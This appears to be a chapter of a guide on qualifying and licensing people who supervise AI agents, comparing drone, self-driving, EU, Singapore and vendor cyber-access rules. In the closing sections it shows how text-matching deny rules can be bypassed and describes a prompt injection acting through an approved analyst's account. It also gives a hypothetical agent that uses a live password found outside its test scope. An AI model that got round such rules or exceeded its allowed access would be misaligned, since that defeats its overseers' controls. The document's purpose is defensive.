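A permit for aerial surveys would cover up to 25 drones, and a permit for package delivery up to 100. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, companies that need a certificate would also have to develop a training program and a safety management system, a documented way of finding and reducing risks.

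Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot certificate. The company would judge whether a supervisor has enough training, experience or expertise. The rule would require coordinators to have five hours of supervised experience with the particular make and model, and to complete at least five hours on it every 12 months to stay current. The coordinator requirements resemble the type ratings that airline pilots need, but without an outside examiner.

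Coordinators would also have less control than pilots do, giving high-level commands through a simplified interface while the drone's software determines how to carry them out. *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (DLA Piper, 2025), a summary of public comments, reports that industry groups object that this removes a skilled human as the last safeguard. DroneUp, a drone company, opposes removing the pilot's role and considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term that doesn't match the rigor of pilot certification.

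The objection is strongest for failures that the simplified commands can't solve. If "return" and "land" are both unsafe, a coordinator with excellent flying skills can't use those skills. But if the commands cover nearly all emergencies, knowing which one to choose matters more than being able to steer. An operator of an AI agent in auto mode is in a similar position, because being able to stop the agent at the right moment is useful even if the operator couldn't have written its code.

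Part 108 was still a proposal in early December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the draft final rule had been under White House review since 10 July, and that the FAA's legal deadline to issue it was 7 December. The agency had already missed its deadline for the proposal by almost a year. In January 2026 it reopened public comments on how drones and crewed aircraft should detect and give way to each other, so the final rule may differ on that point. Anyone copying the personnel rules should also check the final text.

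### Britain's user-in-charge and licensed operator

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, the government has to authorize it and name a company or individual, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. That responsibility lasts for the vehicle's lifetime and includes software updates. The authorization states where and in what circumstances each self-driving feature may operate, and whether the feature needs a person in the vehicle who can take over.

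If it does, that person is the "user-in-charge" while the feature is on. Someone who turns on such a feature on a motorway must have a driving license, be sober and awake, and stay in the driving seat, but they don't have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen. When the car reaches roadworks it can't handle, it warns them to take over. The Act doesn't fix how long they have to respond, but an international regulation on automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

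While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. They become responsible for the driving once the warning period ends, whether or not they have taken the wheel. They also lose the immunity if they have tampered with the car so that the feature runs where it isn't authorized.

The British rule is almost the opposite of Claude Code's bypass mode, whose warning dialog places the responsibility on the user. It protects people from becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because they are not blamed for driving they had no duty to watch. The same protection would be hard to justify for bypass mode, since no authority has established that an agent in that mode works safely without supervision.

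A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed company, which the Act calls a "no-user-in-charge operator", must oversee the journey. It must detect and respond to problems such as a breakdown or a passenger in distress. Its staff may advise the car from a control room, for example by identifying an object in the road, but the car's own system should keep final responsibility for how it drives. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) states that the company keeps ultimate legal responsibility even if it hires contractors for some of this work.

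Both the self-driving entity and the licensed operator must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The department suggests checking whether the applicant has relevant convictions or bankruptcies, or has ever misled a regulator. To show competence, a self-driving entity might submit a safety management system that defines each person's role and the skills it requires.

The rules for people in the control room are much less settled. The department asked the public what training, health checks and qualifications remote assistants should have, how long they should work, and how many vehicles one assistant should support at once. Part 108 would require manufacturers to publish how many drones one coordinator can oversee. An organization with many agents needs a similar limit, because a qualified operator who can supervise two agents may not be able to supervise twelve.

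Only part of the British system was in force by late 2026. Permits for automated passenger services, such as driverless taxis and buses, became available on 15 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The department's consultation on the wider system had closed in March, but the government had not responded by 28 July. Another consultation, on the safety principles for authorizing vehicles, ran until 9 September. Under the draft principles, self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

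A company that wants to carry passengers also needs the consent of the relevant local authorities or transport bodies. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) discusses criteria for consent that include road danger, congestion, accessibility and how vehicles deal with emergency services. Requiring consent gives a say to a body that represents the people who bear the risk. Inside a company, the equivalent would be to ask the finance team for consent before letting the billing team run unattended agents on a database that both use.

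### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (2024) regulates how organizations choose supervisors for some uses of AI, but it doesn't license organizations to use agents. It calls an organization that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". Its term "operator" covers deployers, providers, importers and others, so an operator under the Act is usually a company.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are defined mainly by their use. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, but one that corrects a date on an invoice page would not. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Providers must design each system so that these people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system.

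The requirement for authority is easy to overlook. A recruiter may see that an agent is rejecting qualified applicants and know how to stop it, but be afraid to delay a hiring campaign that a director wants finished by Friday. Training that recruiter would not be enough to comply with the Act.

The Act doesn't define competence by an exam, a degree or years of experience. It leaves deployers free to organize their own staff and resources, although they must follow the provider's instructions, which can describe the oversight a system needs. It is stricter about systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The requirement to verify separately is important because the Australian nurses whom Westbrook and colleagues observed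 rarely made their double checks independently.

A duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. In its original form, it requires providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, given their experience and how they will use it. Under the European Commission's guidance, companies need neither certificates nor tests of employees' knowledge to comply. A company could therefore meet the duty by running a sensible course, without knowing whether anyone who took it can stop an agent.

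In 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In November 2025, the Commission had also proposed replacing companies' literacy duty with a duty on the Commission and national governments to encourage literacy. A company should check the amended wording before it tells employees that the law requires a particular course.

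### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework recommends that organizations limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and prepare the agent's users.

The organization can limit the risks in advance by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools and access. It then decides which actions a person must approve, such as irreversible ones. It should also check whether this oversight works in practice, because people can come to trust an agent too much. Responsibilities should be clear inside the organization and in its contracts with vendors.

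The framework distinguishes employees who use agents in their work from people who only interact with one, such as customers. Customers need to know what the agent can do and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Employees also need training, partly so they keep the basic skills for work the agent takes over. But the framework doesn't require employees to pass a test or have a minimum amount of experience, so an organization could follow it conscientiously and still choose a poor supervisor for an agent.

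Most of these rules have someone in charge, but they differ on who decides whether that person is good enough:

| Rule | Person in charge | What the person needs | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 108 (proposed) | Operations supervisor | Suitable training, experience or expertise | The company |
| Part 108 (proposed) | Flight coordinator | Five supervised hours on the model | The company, to a fixed minimum |
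| Automated Vehicles Act | User-in-charge | A driving license and fitness to drive | The state |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Staff of a licensed operator | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Person assigned to oversight | Competence, training and authority | The company, subject to enforcement |
| Singapore's framework | Employee who uses an agent | Training suited to the work | The company |

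The state tests individuals only where they may have to take over a dangerous machine within seconds. Elsewhere, companies have a lot of discretion, so an organization that wants a reliable standard for its agent operators will usually have to write one itself.

### Utah's permission for a prescribing AI

A permission can also belong to a particular AI system and grow as the system builds up a record. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the arrangement that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and a physician's role shrinks in stages:

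- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterward.
- After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

Individual qualification is still required, since the reviewer must be a physician. But the AI gets more freedom based on how many patients it has treated, not on the physician's seniority. Until then, the short list of treatments limits the harm it can do.

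Suppose the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 2.95%. By the usual statistical convention, an error rate of up to about 3% therefore remains plausible. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives nearly the same upper limit, which falls to 0.6% after 500 cases.

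| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 patients | Chance of no errors in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 5% | Almost zero |

A system that makes a mistake with one patient in 100 would still have a better than one-in-three chance of completing the first stage without an error. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, where most mistakes would probably cause irritation or fail to help. It would be much less acceptable at a company whose agents make 1,080 software changes a day, because an error rate of 3% would mean about 32 bad changes daily. The company would need about 3,000 changes in a row without an error to make an error rate above 0.1% implausible.

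The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. If the physician missed half of them, a clean record of 100 would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%. This is a realistic concern because seeing the AI's choice first can influence the physician's judgment. To test the physician as well as the AI, the company could have a second physician prescribe for some of the same patients without seeing the AI's answer.

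An AI's record may also lack rare cases. If one patient in 200 has a condition that makes a common treatment unsuitable, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it. The record would then contain no evidence about how the AI handles such patients. Similarly, an organization that tests an agent on 100 invoice corrections could see a perfect record because no colleague happened to be working on the same files. It should deliberately add difficult cases to the test.

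The second stage works only for mistakes that someone can correct in time. A physician who finds a poor choice the next day can phone the patient and change the treatment. The same delay would be fine for an agent that edits code on a separate branch, but not for one that sends money or publishes data.

The value of the weekly sample depends on its size. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and an update raises its error rate to 5%. A sample of 20 would include at least one error 64% of the time, and a sample of 60 would include one 95% of the time. An organization that copies this scheme should therefore restart the count, or at least enlarge the sample, whenever the model changes. It should also decide in advance how many errors will send the system back to an earlier stage.

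### Certificates for an agent's autonomy

An outside body could also decide how much autonomy an agent may have. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a specific combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, so the same programming agent might get a higher level in an isolated container than on a live customer database.

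The developer would apply with a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy. The certifier could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment would require renewal, although small changes could go through a faster review.

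Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's autonomy level by first giving it tasks without any help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as fully autonomous. If not, a person becomes more involved in each further round, starting with simple approvals, until the agent reaches that rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This test could give a reckless agent too low a level. An agent that never asks before acting and often fails would miss the target alone and might reach it only after a person corrected its work, so the test would classify it as needing a closely involved user. But in everyday use, nothing would make it wait for that user. A certifier would also need to test whether the agent stops when it should, not just whether it can finish the task.

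Agents with several modes also complicate certification. A certificate for Claude Code in Manual mode would mean little if the operator could restart it in bypass mode. Either the certificate has to cover the most autonomous mode available, or the company's administrator has to lock the modes it doesn't cover.

Even a well-designed certificate would describe only the agent's behavior. An agent can ask for consent at the right moment and get it from someone who doesn't understand the question. A company could still use certificates to decide which agents can access production systems, and then test the people who will supervise those agents.

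### What an organization can do that a person cannot

Organizations can pay for precautions and compensation that an individual operator can't. A company can maintain backups, staff a control room around the clock and compensate customers after an accident. An engineer who leaks a customer database could lose their job, but probably couldn't pay for the damage. Under Britain's rules for insured self-driving vehicles, if a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to work out whether that was the software developer or someone else.

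Companies can also combine records from many operators. Ten employees might each see an agent ignore an instruction once and dismiss it as bad luck, but the company's records would show ten similar failures. That is a good reason to make reporting a condition of the permission, as Part 108 would for drones.

The threat of losing a permission can influence organizational decisions that individual users don't control. British regulators will be able to fine a self-driving entity or licensed operator, or suspend its authorization or license. This gives managers a reason to fix a bad system instead of blaming the person who was using it. Accident inspectors will also investigate causes without assigning blame, which should make employees more willing to describe their own mistakes.

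### Diffuse responsibility

Holding the organization responsible can also leave nobody inside it feeling responsible. If an agent overwrites a colleague's work with a force push, the operator may blame the automated reviewer for allowing it, the administrator may say the team asked for that access, and the manager may say everyone completed the training. Each explanation may be true, and the company may pay for the damage without anyone changing anything. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt personally accountable checked their instruments more often, so a rule that weakens that feeling could make supervision worse.

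Named roles are a partial solution. Part 108 would make the operations supervisor the final authority on safety while the company remained responsible as the operator. An organization that uses AI agents could likewise name one person for each high-autonomy use. That person needs the power to stop the agents, limit how many run at once and refuse new access, because otherwise the company has only decided in advance whom to blame.

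A company's permission is also weak evidence of the skill of the person on duty. A firm with an excellent safety record can give the night shift to a new employee who has never stopped an agent. For uses that could harm customers or other teams, the organization's permission should therefore depend on having a qualified operator for every session. For lower-risk work, the named person could decide who is ready.

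### The burden on small firms

Much of the work of getting a permission is the same for firms of any size. If the documents, training and reports take 200 hours a year, they use about 2.2% of the working time of a five-person company, assuming 1,800 hours per person. For a company of 500, the share is about 0.02%. Large companies may therefore find strict rules tolerable, and even useful if the rules keep smaller competitors out.

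DLA Piper reports that small drone operators and public safety agencies made a similar complaint about Part 108, saying the proposal was designed for large, well-funded companies. The lighter permits partly answer this objection, since the FAA would require a full safety management system only for certificates. But a small company that wants to fly regularly over crowded areas could need a certificate even with only a few drones, because the people below face the same danger whoever owns the drones.

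Requiring approval for every area could burden operators of any size. The Drone Service Providers Alliance and others argued that it would recreate the waiver system that Part 108 is supposed to replace. They prefer clear criteria that companies can check for themselves. That approach suits AI agents well when the criteria are easy to verify, such as whether the agent runs in a container with no network access and no real customer data.

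The British department's approach to finances would also help small firms. The department suggests that a self-driving entity could prove it has enough money for the scale of its plans through insurance or an overdraft instead of cash reserves. A five-person software company could similarly use a sandbox managed by its vendor and hire an outside specialist to test its backups. One of the five would still need the ability and authority to stop the agent, even when the owner is running it.

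## Restricting frontier models to verified users

An organization can only give its employees models that vendors will provide. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve some abilities of their strongest models for users who have passed checks, a practice called tiered access, and in 2026 the US government began to influence who those users are. A vendor's approval can't replace the company's own decision about who runs agents unsupervised, because the vendors' programs restrict what a model will help with, not how long it works without asking anyone.

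### Skills and autonomy

If an ordinary customer asks an agent to write an exploit, which is code that breaks into a system through a flaw in its software, the model may refuse or a classifier may block the request. The same request can go through for an approved security firm. This approval does not determine the agent's mode, so an ordinary customer can run an agent in bypass mode, and an approved firm can use Manual mode for everything.

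Most proposals behind tiered access also concern dangerous skills or knowledge. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argued that developers should give people controlled access to powerful models instead of publishing them. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can limit what people do with it, watch for misuse and change the rules later. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have.

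In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying a banking rule, "know your customer", to companies that rent out computing power. These companies would verify the identity of their largest customers and keep records. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies in January 2024. Such checks concern who can build or run a powerful model, regardless of its skills or autonomy.

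Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, but these would assess the agent, not its user. Checking whether a particular person can supervise an autonomous agent is therefore still up to their employer.

### Anthropic's program for security work

Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a handful of partners in April 2026, through an initiative called Project Glasswing. In October it reorganized its wider scheme for security professionals into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

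| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with the owner's permission, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 |

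People can review their own code or fix known flaws without applying. Some acts, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden in every tier. The safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, don't change.

An individual must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization must provide its legal name, address and registration number, and every applicant must describe their security work. Red Team Access has much stricter requirements. A company with its own team of testers must prove that it has a serious security program, for example with a recognized certificate or a bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. It must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. It must also show the team's ability, which it can do with professional certifications, public research or a redacted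 test report.

An organization's approval covers work on its own systems. A security firm needs a second approval to work for clients. Those clients usually don't prompt the model and receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed.

On the Enterprise plan, an administrator must then assign access to particular roles. On the smaller Team plan, every user gets access automatically, so a company with two security engineers and a sales department can't limit it to the engineers.

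If an organization exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The June version, described in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, had three levels built around one model, GPT-5.5.

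The current version, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some models refuse less often when an approved user does defensive work, such as analyzing malware. Daybreak Red covers authorized attacks and vulnerability research, and OpenAI offers it only to approved businesses, apart from a few individual exceptions. Users need Red for reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and organizations with Red need further approval to use the specialized model GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported that the program had thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces in September.

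OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. It can withdraw approval from someone who no longer has a qualifying key on the account. To regain approval, that person must add a new key, repeat the identity check and apply again.

Daybreak also separates approval from use. OpenAI approves the organization, an administrator enables access for a role or project, and in Codex the user turns on a switch that is off by default. An approved engineer can therefore work with weaker safeguards when a task requires them, and keep the usual ones the rest of the time. A company could set up bypass mode the same way, so that even a qualified operator has to turn it on for a specific task.

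A broader check applies outside security work. OpenAI introduced verification for organizations in April 2025 for access to its advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under OpenAI's current *API Organization Verification* rules, the company may ask for business records, a government ID or both before a customer can use certain models and features. One person can verify only one account or organization. This makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new company name, but it could also cause trouble for someone who runs two honest businesses.

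### The government's actions in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government to determine, using classified tests, whether its model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license for releasing a model.

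Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just released Fable 5 widely while tightly limiting access to the more advanced Mythos 5. Anthropic argued that it had to disable both models for everyone, according to Fortune (2026).

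The government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes, so most of what is known about its reasons comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

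Nationality is a poor measure of whether someone will use a model safely. The order barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, who presumably know more than most people about how its models fail, but allowed Americans with no experience to use them.

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. The memo also described this as not the company's preferred long-term approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

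The restrictions on Anthropic ended on 30 June. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House would now decide which companies could get early access to new models. One said that the choice of partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (CNBC, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

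Under its own rules, Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", which confirms that the government has some part in choosing users. Members of Project Glasswing can keep using current models without a new approval. The rules don't specify who would decide if Anthropic and the government disagreed about an applicant.

Officials completed the voluntary framework around the start of August. It covers closed US models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The administration had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that even the list of covered models was unclear.

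### Whether this amounts to licensing

Several critics argue that the government has created a licensing system without calling it one. Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that this resulted from several steps combined rather than any single one. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so its consent was hardly free. Ramkumar's reporting supports this, since industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping a voluntary review would be risky.

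The criticism comes from more than one political side. Conner works at a progressive think tank, while the Foundation for American Innovation generally favors lighter regulation of technology. In June, its *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion as Conner.

Others read the order more literally. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as expanding voluntary oversight without formal licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that Section 3(c) rules out an agency that approves AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. It adds that the order nevertheless creates a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

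For 18 days, the word "license" was literally accurate for Anthropic's two models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter of 30 June said a license was "no longer required" to export or transfer them. This included "deemed" exports, which can occur when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. OpenAI, by contrast, followed a request, and no public order compelled it. The critics' description therefore fits how the leading companies had to behave that summer, even though the June order itself created no license.

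An informal system can be worse for applicants than an open one, because a company applying for an ordinary license can usually read the criteria, learn why it failed and appeal. Conner also worries about favoritism. An administration could, for example, approve one political party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the other's. He wants Congress to write the rules and give companies access to the courts.

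David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, objects to the restrictions themselves. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he warns against departing from the pro-innovation strategy that Trump announced a year earlier.

Anyone who relies on one of these models should also plan for suddenly losing access to it. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had to disable both models abruptly. A company that has trained its operators on a single model may have to switch them to another model overnight, and their qualification may not apply to the new one.

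### What approval says about supervision

Suppose a bank's security team has Red Team Access. An experienced tester starts an agent in auto mode and tells it to attack a copy of the payment system. The agent finds a password for the live system and begins to use it. Anthropic has verified the bank, and the right manager has authorized the test, but no one can tell from this whether the tester will notice the agent's mistake and stop it in time.

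Professional certifications come closest to a test of ability. Some, such as OSCP, require candidates to break into practice machines, so they are decent evidence of task skill. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers with more task skill found more hidden defects. But breaking into a machine is different from supervising an agent that does it. A team can qualify with conference talks instead, and Defense Access requires no evidence of skill beyond a description of the applicant's work.

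Anthropic's security requirements probably do more to prevent accidents. Organizations with Red Team Access must control outgoing network traffic, which could stop an agent from reaching the live system even when no one is watching. They must also use company-controlled devices and run background checks on staff.

Vendor approval can make supervision more important, because it reduces the model's refusals, which are a safeguard. A model that might have refused to attack the payment system under standard access becomes more likely to carry out the attack, including against the wrong target. An organization should therefore require more of operators who have a vendor's approval than of those who don't, and should still apply its own test.

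### Legitimate users who fail the checks

Large organizations have an advantage when they apply because they already have registration documents, security certificates and someone to fill in the forms. An independent researcher can get only the lowest tier from either company. Anthropic offers small testing firms an alternative to the usual industry credentials, but they need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about their services and recent evidence of work.

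Verification can also fail for reasons unrelated to risk. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing Anthropic's verification instantly but failing OpenAI's, even though the identity check had succeeded. In another, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer reports being locked out after submitting a Taiwanese ID in Chinese for an account in English. Both accounts are unconfirmed, and they don't show how common such failures are. But under OpenAI's rules, support staff can't override a verification decision, and the company has acknowledged that some people lost Daybreak Blue because of a technical error on its side and had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

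Even an accurate check may reject many honest applicants, because there are so many of them. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 50 of them intend harm, and the check rejects 80% of those 50 and 5% of everyone else. It would reject 40 harmful applicants and about 498 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten rejections would be mistakes. It would also admit ten people who intend harm. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever harmful applicants are rare, which is a strong reason to have a person review appeals.

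The two companies also set different limits on who can get access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an organization to hand over its access. OpenAI lists defense and law enforcement organizations among Daybreak's existing users. A police contractor could therefore fail Anthropic's check and pass OpenAI's with the same evidence.

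The vendors mainly reply that rejected applicants keep ordinary access, which is enough for most everyday security work. Anthropic also aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and community banks. The money helps with cost, a real barrier for these organizations, but it doesn't help someone whose ID the software can't read.

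### Misuse of approved accounts

An approved user can turn malicious, sell access or lose control of an account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and describes them as one layer among several.

Some of the other layers make stolen access less useful. Daybreak's physical keys stop an attacker who has only a password. For Defense Access, Anthropic makes organizations replace API keys, the codes that programs use to connect to a model, at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random point in that week will work for three and a half days on average, which is still plenty of time for an agent that works around the clock. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access altogether.

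An attacker may not need to steal a verified user's account or device. If an approved security analyst asks an agent to examine a suspicious file and a prompt injection in it succeeds, the resulting activity comes from the analyst's own account and device while the analyst is signed in. The identity check correctly identifies the analyst but does nothing to prevent the attack, so the analyst's choice of sandbox matters much more.

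Verification is more useful after something has gone wrong, because it links activity to a known person or organization. Anthropic requires members of its program to let it retain data so it can look for misuse, and in June it said it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Knowing that an account can be traced probably deters some people too. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no such record with any vendor.

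Data retention has drawbacks, especially for security teams whose prompts may describe unfixed flaws in their own systems. Anthropic admits that its policy causes real problems with customers. It exempts some organizations and plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control.

### Open-weight models and the value of time

A vendor can restrict only a model that it controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer then loses control of the model.

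On 17 July 2026, five weeks after Anthropic released Fable, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, and had beaten them on at least one independent benchmark. This suggests that a restriction may matter for months rather than years. Kimi K3 still may not match Mythos at hacking, because Fable is a limited version of Mythos and a good general score can hide a weakness in one field. The US framework has a related gap, since it exempts open-weight models released by US companies.

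The best reply is that a few months can be enough to fix many of the flaws an attacker would use. OpenAI calls this period the "defender's window" and wants defenders to use most of its subsidized access within six months. How much the time is worth depends on how quickly they make repairs:

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Left after three months | Left after six months |
|---|---|---|
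| 5% | 86% | 74% |
| 20% | 51% | 26% |
| 40% | 22% | 5% |

These rates are hypothetical and don't account for new flaws. A three-month lead would greatly help a company that fixes 40% of its flaws each month, but it would do little for a water utility with one part-time technician and equipment that it can't easily switch off. Such a utility may benefit more from help with repairs than from earlier access to a better model. OpenAI seems to recognize this, because its program includes training and technical assistance.

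The argument for delaying access applies much better to dangerous skills than to autonomy. Delaying an attacker's access to a skilled model gives defenders a chance to prepare, but a company doesn't become safer from its own agents just because they arrive a few months later. An employee can also avoid vendor checks by downloading an open-weight model and running it as an agent with no approval prompts. The company's limits on database access would still apply to that agent.

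## Enforcing, reviewing and withdrawing permission

A company can build some of its permission rules into the agent's software or the systems the agent works on. It relies on people to follow the rest and on someone to notice when they don't.

### From a written rule to an enforced one

Suppose a company decides that agents must never force-push to a shared branch. The effect of this rule depends on where the company puts it:

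- In the staff handbook, it works only if each operator remembers it.
- In the instruction file that Claude reads at the start of a session, it influences what Claude tries to do. But Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that such instructions don't change what Claude Code allows.
- In Claude Code's settings, as a deny rule, it makes the software block a matching command, whatever the model proposes.
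- On the server that holds the repository, it stops the push from any agent, tool or person.

The deny rule can be bypassed because it matches the text of a command. A rule against commands that begin with "git push --force" doesn't match "git push -f", which does the same thing. Anthropic similarly warns that an extra space can be enough to get around rules meant to limit a download command to one website. The company should therefore enforce whatever it can on the server, and reserve the agent's settings for what only they can control, such as the mode.

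### Defaults and requirements

A default is a starting value that users can change, while a requirement is a limit that they can't. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a separate file for each. If users change a managed default during a session, Codex restores it at the next launch. If a user's setting conflicts with the requirements file, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user.

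OpenAI's configuration for its own staff, described in *Running Codex safely*, requires the sandbox but sets Auto-review only as a default. To make Auto-review compulsory, an administrator would also have to list it as the only permitted reviewer in the requirements file.

Claude Code keeps both kinds of setting in one managed file, which overrides the developer's own settings files according to Anthropic's *Managed settings*. An administrator therefore has to know which lines are only defaults. A short file could look like this:

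```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "manual",
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "deny": ["Read(**/.env)"]
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true
}
```

- The "defaultMode" line starts sessions in Manual mode. It is only a default, because the developer can still switch to auto mode with a keystroke.
- The "disableBypassPermissionsMode" line is a requirement. It makes bypass mode unavailable.
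- The "deny" line stops Claude's file tools from opening files named ".env" in the project, which often contain passwords.
- The last line makes Claude Code ignore permission rules that developers or projects have added, such as a rule that allows every Python command.

To require Manual mode rather than just make it the default, the administrator would also have to disable auto mode. Similarly, a managed model setting only sets the default, and the administrator needs a list of available models to restrict the choice.

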